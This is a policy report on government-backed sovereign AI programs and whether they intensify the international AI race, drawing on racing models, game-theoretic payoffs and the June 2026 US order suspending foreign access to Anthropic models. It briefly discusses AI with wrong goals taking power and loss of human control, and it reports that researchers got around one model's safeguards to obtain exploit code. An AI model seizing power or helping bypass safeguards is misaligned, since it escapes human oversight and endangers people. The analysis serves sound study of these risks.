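# Sovereign AI programs and the international AI race

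## What sovereign AI programs are and what it means to race

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort to give a country its own AI computing, models or data, so that it depends less on foreign suppliers. Such programs became common after OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The AI industry's basic input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run models, and it was and remains very unevenly distributed among countries. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries combined.

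The idea of sovereign AI grew out of "digital sovereignty", the older claim that a state should control the digital technology its society depends on (Chavez, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, 2024). The phrase "sovereign AI" became common after February 2024, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai that every country needs it. Ray points out in *Sovereign remedies* (2025) that Huang was then finishing a tour of Asia that ended in deals for national language models and supercomputers. Nvidia's interest in selling chips to such projects doesn't make Huang wrong, but it helps explain how quickly the phrase spread.

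People still use the term "sovereign AI" for very different things. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* lists national language models, domestic chip factories and laws that require data to stay in the country, and calls the concept underspecified. In September 2026, the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* still found no global consensus on its meaning. The definition at the head of this section is close to the one in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS requires a government role, an explicit national interest and real public investment in compute, models or data, so a law about where data must be stored does not qualify without funding.

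### Three aims under one label

Most commonly, a government wants to host computing in its own country. Abu Dhabi's government sponsors a $3.54 billion cloud service, which the American company Oracle operates on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips inside the emirate. On a much smaller scale, the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared servers and hopes to have about 100 users in the first year. CNAS counts both as sovereign AI projects. Both give local users somewhere to run or train a model, though neither produces a new one by itself.

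A government may also adapt a foreign model to local needs. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) anyone can download, run and modify. The local team continues training the model on text in its own language, then trains it to follow instructions in that language. Taiwan did this in 2023 with a $7.4 million project called TAIDE, which combined Llama models from the American company Meta with Taiwanese government and media text. One purpose was to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which must by Chinese law adhere to "core socialist" values. According to Chavez, the team behind Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, trained version 1 from scratch, built version 2 on Llama and based a third on Google's Gemma.

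The most ambitious aim is to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. South Korea is the clearest recent case. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion for training data. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, described a choice between a "mid-tier" model and one able to compete with the world's leaders. The ministry chose the latter, although it says it will measure the model against the leading Chinese open models, not the strongest American systems. The project is due to start in March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

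Ambitions like Seoul's are rare. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, wrote that "Only the US and China seek to dominate the frontier". The Korean plan is consistent with that if "dominate" is read strictly, but a country can compete without expecting to dominate. Countries also have many options between adapting a foreign model and competing at the frontier. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch and accepted that it would perform below the frontier. In June 2026, CNAS knew of 21 from-scratch projects, all short of the frontier.

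### The layers and the count

CNAS sorts projects into three layers. Infrastructure covers data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers or companies access to them. Models covers both training and adaptation. Data covers national datasets and collections of text for AI development. Other analysts add separate layers for energy, chips and applications, but these three are enough to see where governments put their effort.

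CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries and the European Union as of mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments added 51 in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Of the 41 added in 2026, 80 percent were infrastructure projects, up from 62 percent in the previous half-year, and just 5 percent involved data. Across all 184 projects, 59 percent were for infrastructure, 32 percent for models and 9 percent for data.

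Sovereign AI projects are spread across many countries, but 40 percent of those countries have only one each. Ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects, led by India with 11. CNAS says that only a handful of places have working programs in all three layers, and gives India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan as examples. Investment is more concentrated than projects. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds, though these totals mix announced intentions with money already spent.

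CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts 184 projects using deliberately generous criteria, and does not include the United States or China. A model or data project qualifies with $250,000 of public money and an infrastructure project with $2 million. The index sets these thresholds low to avoid confusing a country's wealth with its ambition. Projects that a government has announced but not begun can also count if there is a documented commitment. The list starts in December 2022, so the steep rise from one project partly reflects the starting date. Governments have owned large computers since the middle of the twentieth century, and Chavez found in 2024 that eight of the ten most powerful supercomputers on the standard public ranking belonged to governments or had government ties.

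The index is therefore good evidence that many governments want a role in AI. But it counts a modest language model the same as a multibillion-dollar data centre, so it is a poor guide to how many of them could compete with the leading developers.

### Public money and private firms

Some national AI programs come close to being government laboratories staffed by civil servants. Singapore's government launched SEA-LION with about $52 million in funding, and AI Singapore, a national research program, develops it. The French state owns the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris and spent about $44 million on new AI chips for it in 2024. But Hugging Face, an American company, had already used Jean Zay to train an open language model, so even this state-owned machine has served a private developer.

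Elsewhere the state owns a company. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, which invests in Arabic language models, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Other states subsidise private companies and leave the work to them. In South Korea's older national model project, which began in 2025, SK Telecom led a consortium that received government grants but bought its own processors. The new frontier project would involve the state more. The ministry intends to take equity so that the public shares in any returns, will require companies to match the government's investment, and is considering a special purpose company to hold the whole project. Japan has a comparable plan, with around $6 billion for a model to be developed by a consortium called Noetra, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

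In Britain, the initiative came from Cosine, a private AI firm. It signed up the bank HSBC, the telecoms group BT and the arms maker BAE to help build a frontier model called Lumen Sovereign, as Constantin reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026). The plan is to train it on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer. Whether a project like this belongs on the CNAS list is a matter of judgement, because a company cannot qualify merely by advertising its product as sovereign, but a dedicated allocation of public computing time can count as government support.

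The two leading powers, the United States and China, pursue national aims mainly through companies. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind build the leading models. Washington's 2025 AI Action Plan promotes more data centres and energy at home and the export of complete American AI systems. China's government intervenes more, though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still build the models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes an "AI Plus" initiative to put AI into factories, schools and hospitals, and limits on Nvidia chip imports that favour domestic chipmakers.

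These arrangements put different people in charge of how fast a project goes and what precautions it takes. A ministry can refuse to run a job on a computer it owns. If it has instead given the company a grant, it can withhold the next one, but this gives it less influence if the company has other investors. A government that neither owns the computer nor funds the company has to legislate.

### What counts as a race

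Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if no rival could get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

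If every team knows the others' capabilities and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster; with a lead of 1 or more, it can choose full safety. When the leader's safety level is 0.3, the runner-up could draw level only by abandoning every precaution. Winning that way would make disaster certain, so the runner-up has no reason to try. A third-place team does not affect the leader's choice.

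Real developers do not know each other's capabilities as exactly as the model assumes, and nobody can measure a level of safety precisely. The model still shows why it is useful to have a separate word for a contestant. A contestant is a developer close enough to the lead that others change their speed or caution because of it, and a country can spend a great deal on AI without becoming one.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which an actor races to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier AI primarily to get there before others. The paper defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It also argues that a race needs a finish line. For example, "there is no GDP race", because no level of national income ends the contest. The paper's proposed finish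 line for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The broader definition also includes a company that skips a month of testing to release a product before its competitor, whether or not winning would let it dominate anyone.

Much of what is called an AI race has no such finish line. Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and applications by 2030, and South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers in the world. These are contests for rank, and a country that misses its target loses some prestige and perhaps some investment. Similarly, a country that loses out in the competition for scarce chips pays more or waits longer. According to Brookings, China's developers compete mostly over efficiency, adoption and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. AGI comes up less often there than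 in the United States, though DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive are exceptions.

Sources disagree about whether states are racing to build the strongest model. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI. A sceptical passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), sees a winner-takes-all contest between the United States and China, but argues that every other country is playing a different game, since it can get good enough AI without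 its own frontier model.

The distinction is sound but not clean. Chinese companies are also trying to build world-class models, and a cheap, strong model can put pressure on the leader even if its makers only wanted customers. South Korea shows how a government can drift from one kind of competition to the other. Its officials told reporters that the contest had entered a completely different phase since April 2026, when Anthropic previewed a model called Claude Mythos, and they now want to concentrate resources that they had earlier spread across competing companies. A rival's advance has thus changed South Korea's pace, but calling the country a contestant would require evidence that a leading developer was hurrying or cutting corners because of it.

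### The question and three answers to it

National programs could make AI development more dangerous in three ways. First, an added competitor might push the others to hurry and take less care. Second, if a model can help its user attack computer networks or design a pathogen, every country that builds its own version creates another set of weights for someone to steal, misuse or publish. Third, agreement between states could become harder as more governments have something to give up. A single program can matter in one of these ways and hardly at all in another. For example, a national data centre that only runs other people's models is unlikely to make anyone hurry, but a treaty that limited compute might have to cover it.

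Rendall and colleagues warn the United States and China that an AI race risks defeat by a rival, war, and the loss of human control over AI. One view extends this warning to middle powers, meaning other states with real economic or technical weight, and holds that more sovereign AI programs would worsen all three risks. Defenders of sovereign AI see the programs as protection from dependence on Washington and Beijing, which they consider a danger in its own right. Someone could accept that argument and still conclude that a Korean or Japanese frontier model would speed up the race. Another view is that government-run programs may be easier to restrain than private firms, because treaties bind governments directly and reach firms only through national law.

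## The view that more national programs make the race more dangerous

People who hold this view expect national programs to escalate in roughly four steps. A government sees another country's AI program as a threat and funds its own. Both governments then relax rules that might slow their developers, to avoid falling behind. Research becomes more secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the work and for rivals to judge who is ahead. Finally, as competitors close in, the leading developer loses the margin that would have let it proceed more cautiously.

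Most warnings about an AI race concern the United States and China, but Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, extends the argument to many states. Frazier distinguishes weak AI sovereignty, in which trusted allies control part of what a country needs, from strong AI sovereignty, in which data, compute, talent and energy are all domestic. Frazier sees the United States moving toward strong sovereignty, and policy debates in India, China, Japan and Canada moving in the same direction. Shortages of talent and electricity still keep many countries dependent on others, but Frazier doubts this will last, because politicians increasingly treat any dependence as a weakness.

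Frazier describes a risk that "the securitization of AI becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Governments that treat AI as a matter of national security cooperate less, and so create the hostile competition they feared. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. It can arise even when no government wants a race, because a program meant purely for defense can still look threatening from abroad.

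### How one program might lead to another

There is some evidence that rivalry makes governments invest. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using official statements, strategies and new institutions since 2017. Following a method that goes back to John Stuart Mill, Wang chose countries that differ in most respects but share an outcome, and then looked for a common cause. The shared outcome was greater state capacity in AI, which Wang assessed by whether each government had become better able to direct industry, raise money, provide things like training and research networks, and gather information for policy.

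Wang found that the sharper the rivalry leaders perceived, the more they invested in these abilities. Officials in Washington have called China a strategic competitor since 2017, and Wang rates the American build-up as the most extensive of the four. Singapore and Brazil provide stronger evidence, because size alone would predict the opposite result. Singapore is a city-state whose leaders describe AI as a matter of national survival. It has a funding target of about $10 billion and a "strong" rating for all four abilities. Brazil, with more than 200 million people and no serious regional rival, did not officially link AI to sovereignty until 2024 and planned to spend about $4 billion.

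Wang also describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which a government that builds new AI institutions gets better at competing, and its leaders then become more inclined to see AI as a competition. Allies can enter this cycle too. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, cooperate on security while competing to lead the Gulf in AI.

However, four cases can establish little more than a plausible pattern. All four governments increased their capacity, so the study includes no country whose leaders saw a rivalry and did nothing about it. Wang also uses official statements as evidence of both what leaders perceived and what they built, which makes a link between the two easier to find. France fits the theory badly. Wang did not expect very large investments there because French leaders name no particular rival, yet President Macron announced a €109 billion plan and presented it as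 France's answer to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre venture. Above all, Wang measured state capacity, and a state can gain capacity without building AI any faster or less carefully.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe the escalation as a set of feedback loops. They use system dynamics, a method that represents a situation as quantities that raise or lower one another, often after a delay. The first loops run inside a single country:

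1. As a country puts more AI chips to work, it needs more electricity, water and skilled workers.
2. Demand outruns supply, and the government invests to close the gap.
3. The new capacity arrives after a delay and allows further growth, which opens the next gap.

If the investment comes too late, the shortage suppresses demand and growth stalls. Delays also differ by resource, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power or cooling water.

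Another loop connects a country to its adversary. Once a government compares its AI with an adversary's, it sees growth in the adversary's AI as a threat and puts more workers, power and infrastructure into its own. In the model, both sides behave the same way, so the adversary responds with further growth. Either side can also try to slow the other, for example through cyberattacks, economic pressure or physical strikes. Clancy and Naugle point out that on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain.

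Clancy and Naugle call their qualitative model preliminary. They did not fit it to data and leave numerical simulation to future work, so it cannot show whether rivalry is strong enough to overcome the shortages that slow growth in each country. In their own sketches, growth levels off as resources run out. They also assume that AI will lead to strategic competition, so their diagrams are not independent evidence that it will. The model does help clarify when an additional program would matter, because its arms-race loop starts when a government regards another country's program as an adversary's. A Canadian program that worried no other government would add to world demand for chips and power but would not start that loop. The model also tracks national power, not safety, so even if it produced a full arms race, it would not show how carefully anyone was building AI.

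### Giving up rules and openness

The race becomes more dangerous only if governments or developers give up precautions as well as spend money. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the reasoning that might lead them to do so the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up the resulting policy as "win first, tidy up later". The reasoning is that the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs any harm that oversight could prevent in the meantime.

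Abiri's main example is the United States. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, saying its "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year moratorium on such laws. China made a narrower concession when its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and controls on political content.

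There are similar signs among middle powers. Frazier notes that Macron courted investors around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 by promising to simplify EU regulation, while his government promoted the French developer Mistral. British ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill, and Abiri reports that they worried about scaring off investment. But France and Britain seem to have been competing for investment rather than acting out of fear that a rival would reach AGI first. Competition for investment may put much the same pressure on regulation, but it would exist without any sovereign AI program.

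Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice is a bad bargain even on its own terms, because it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules cause long delays, and winning without them makes a country safer. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Rules can also save time. A testing scheme run by Britain's financial regulator cut the time firms needed for authorisation by 40 percent. Governments may still accept the bargain if they believe in it.

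It is harder to know how much of the deregulation the race has caused. As Abiri acknowledges, technology companies prefer fewer rules anyway, and a foreign rival gives them a patriotic reason to ask for fewer. More national programs would give lobbyists more rivals to cite, but lobbyists in Washington can already cite China, and a Korean or Japanese model would probably add little to their case. The effect could be larger in countries where AI has not yet become a security issue.

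Openness is the other precaution at stake. Frazier expects research that once crossed borders freely to move into national laboratories with security clearances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that legislation and public debate need time and information, and that a race leaves less of both. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals would also find it harder to work together on safety research. Secrecy does make research harder for others to copy, but it would also hide the mistakes that other developers most need to know about.

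### The argument against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win. For the sake of argument, they first grant that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever alone controls it could dominate everyone else. They then list five ways it could still end in catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- People who control obedient AI use it to seize power.
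- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions adds up to social collapse.
- People gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control.

Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its developers intend would directly remove only the first of these. The others also need political and social solutions, such as agreements and new laws, which take time.

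Racing would also make the technical problem harder. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as much time to study each generation of models, or use it in their own work, before a more capable one replaced it. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour. A failed test helps only if the developer is able to stop, and a developer in a race may feel that it has to continue.

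Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much a country would gain by winning the race. A country that is slightly ahead may not be able to dominate anyone, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before its lead grew. To show how these points affect the decision to race, they assign payoffs to two players. The table gives one player's payoff at each stage of the argument. The numbers are illustrative, so only their order matters.

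| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this player races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, which is a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better to race whatever the rival does, because 4 is better than 3 and 2 is better than 0. Both players therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. The bottom row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. A player does better to hold back if the rival holds back and to race if the rival races, so the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

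That is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about provoking a rival. A country that starts racing may convince others that restraint is hopeless, and so cause the race it was preparing for. They do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, but this gap is the weakest point in their case, because by their own numbers racing would then be the better choice.

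The payoffs cover two players, and the examples are mostly American and Chinese. The fear that one country will dominate the rest, which motivates both the race and a preventive war, applies mainly to states that could plausibly win. The loss of research time applies to any developer working near the frontier under pressure. The stag hunt can also include many states, but cooperation becomes more fragile as their number grows, since with ten possible racers each has to trust nine others. A state counts as a possible racer only if its racing could hurt those that hold back, which excludes a government that trains a modest model in its own language.

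### Three risks, two superpowers and many states

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks, one of which is defeat by a rival. This risk applies mainly to the United States and China, since at most one of them can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. Most middle powers have no realistic chance of winning and would have to live with the result whoever wins.

The argument about war also centres on the two superpowers. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance of power or fear that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the two countries one more reason to fight over it. Part of this argument extends to other nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, as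 the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

Loss of control is the risk that most clearly applies to a race among many states. Developers will disagree about whether a powerful system is safe, and the least cautious may go ahead while the others wait. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If each developer capable of building a catastrophic system has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 10 percent with two developers and about 40 percent with ten. Developers that use the same methods would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the second figure, and those that cannot build such a system do not add to this risk. A 2020 survey cited in the paper found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the developers dismissed safety concerns, but most projects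 of that kind never come near the frontier.

Having more developers could also help. A state that finds a reliable way to control advanced AI has good reason to share it, because an accident abroad could harm everyone. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A national program that published its safety research might therefore reduce the danger, especially if it stayed behind the frontier.

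The claim that the leader will lose its margin for caution comes from an argument in favour of racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in June 2024 that the United States stay well ahead of China so that it could "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes that China would not attack first and that the United States would want to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

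The case against more national programs needs only one part of Aschenbrenner's argument, that only a developer with a comfortable lead can pause. On that reasoning, the danger depends on the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up, not on the number of countries with a program. A new program reduces the leader's margin only if it overtakes the runner-up, so a tenth program far behind the others would not change it. In Armstrong and colleagues' simple model, even a third-place team has no effect.

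### Race talk and actual racing

A sceptic could accept that leaders talk about a race and spend more on AI, but doubt that this makes anyone build faster or less carefully. Talk of a race is useful for winning budgets. Frazier notes that Siam AI in Thailand and Naver in South Korea see AI sovereignty as good for business and have sought state support for it. Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the lobbying behind the American race narrative to the technology industry, which they compare to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats.

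Governments' actions often don't match their talk of a race. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, but Chinese regulators later held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that no race to AGI was under way. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge models, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. The point about investment is weaker now that South Korea and Japan plan to spend billions.

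The sceptic is right that speeches and budgets are poor evidence of racing. South Korea's change of pace after Claude Mythos is better evidence, though it was a response to an American company and not to another national program. Still, governments have to respond to what others say and spend without knowing their intentions. An official who promises to win the AI race may only be trying to persuade a budget committee, but Beijing will hear the promise too. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to join a race if the American narrative takes hold. The spending can also outlast the reason for it, since a government that does intend to race can later train a frontier model in a data centre that a ministry justified with loose talk of a race.

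## Why governments build their own AI: dependence on two powers

Governments that fund their own AI usually say they want to avoid depending on other countries. When a hospital or ministry uses a leading American model, it sends its requests to servers that an American company controls, and it has no copy of the model. The company or the American government can end the service, which would leave the customer with only the AI it can run itself.

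Europe has a lot to lose from this dependence. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Some European institutions had begun to reduce their reliance on foreign suppliers before AI became the main worry. The European Parliament replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands moved public-sector systems off Microsoft.

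Leicht's *The Moonshot* takes this argument furthest. It reasons that if access to frontier AI becomes essential to an economy, nothing cheaper is good enough, and the United States cannot be relied on to supply it, any reasonable country would conclude that it needs its own frontier AI, whatever the cost. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, accepts this logic but has long doubted the premises, because developers slightly behind the leader might be good enough, a bilateral deal with Washington might hold, or a different technical approach might let latecomers catch up. Leicht now thinks the evidence increasingly favours the worst case, in which anything short of competing at the frontier is "sovereignty theatre".

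Dependent countries risk coercion as well as interrupted service. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht imagines a dominant power that wants another country's land or a military base there. A country with no economic leverage could do little to resist.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and AI pioneer, objects to the concentration of power itself. He told Fortune that AI sovereignty is about democracy and a world order in which no country can use technology to dominate the others. He wants to avoid "two hegemons who each control part of the world". This worry applies however either government behaves today, because a country with an overwhelming advantage can win concessions without cutting off anyone's access, and other countries would have no protection if a worse government later inherited that advantage.

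A national program would have to achieve much more to serve Bengio's goal of preventing domination by two powers than to protect a country against a cut-off. A modest model on domestic servers could keep a tax office running through an embargo, but it would not restrain the United States or China. To do that, middle powers would need a system close to the frontier, or control of something that both countries want. The programs that would do most to prevent domination by two powers are therefore also the most likely to join the AI race.

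### The American order of June 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The project was meant to let defenders fix their code before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would add about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* listed India, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body to join.

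A week later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

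Until then, American export controls had mainly restricted chips and other hardware, as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

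Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order withheld a leading model from foreigners because of an ability they could easily find elsewhere.

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On the same day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it limited the model to a small group of trusted partners. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* put the number of partners at 20. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

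The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government later dropped the limits on OpenAI too.

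Americans and foreigners thus lost Fable 5 for the same period of nearly three weeks. Nationality mattered more in who regained access to Mythos 5. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) that ENISA received it only in September, three months after the first partners.

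A national data centre would not have kept Fable 5 running in any country, because Anthropic held the only copies of the weights. It could have run an open-weight model that the country had already downloaded, which no foreign government can switch off remotely. That includes American models, which CNAS finds make up three-fifths of the foreign models that national projects build on. But a downloaded model becomes outdated if its developer stops publishing newer versions.

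### What governments said and did

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the cybersecurity risks a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, called for faster investment in research and advanced computing.

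In the short term, the EU could do little except negotiate. It had held talks with the White House by 25 June, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists ENISA and NATO among the institutions that lost access, but also describes ENISA as still in talks with Anthropic days before the order.

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption from the order and heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain was refused despite its privileged position. Its AI Security Institute was one of the few organisations to test Mythos and Fable before their release, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same debate, the minister cited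 £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, made up of £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan, but presented it as investment already in progress rather than a response to the order.

Other British politicians drew conclusions that would worry critics of an AI race. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that AI capability was now the central question for national security. The American government had justified its order as a precaution, but Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, responded to it by criticising Britain's regulatory approach for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity.

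The shutdown revived India's debate about relying on foreign suppliers, as Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) report in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*. India had been hedging for months. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supply chains, at its AI summit in February, and added four computing programs of its own in the first half of 2026.

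Like Britain, Canada was an ally whose citizens the order treated the same as other foreigners. Anthropic's staff in Canada could have lost access to their employer's models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, named Canada as one of the countries the EU should pool its computing capacity with.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune that Europeans had always known about their dependence but had never really felt it. Still, she questioned whether Europe should try to catch up, since closing the gap might not justify the cost if American systems were better by only a few percentage points. She recommended smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

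### Do programs cause racing, or does racing cause programs?

Much of the growth in sovereign AI came before the June order, so the order cannot have caused all of it. The European Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package includes new legislation on chips and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission is seeking about €422 billion in investment over a decade but has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only around 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed pressure from Washington.

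Britain made its latest sovereign AI announcements at London Tech Week, in the same week as the order, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026).

The project counts do not show an effect either. CNAS's tally of new projects fell from 51 in late 2025 to 41 in early 2026. But the second period ended on 30 June, only 18 days after the order, and few governments can design and fund a program that quickly, so the fall is very weak evidence of how governments reacted.

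But the fear of a cut-off can be enough to make a government act. CNAS found that the number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year and that these now make up about 40 percent of all model projects. It attributes the increase to governments' worry about losing foreign suppliers. Nolan adds that unexpected American tariffs and President Trump's demand that Denmark give up Greenland had already made dependence on the United States look risky. When Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, presented the June package, she said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids.

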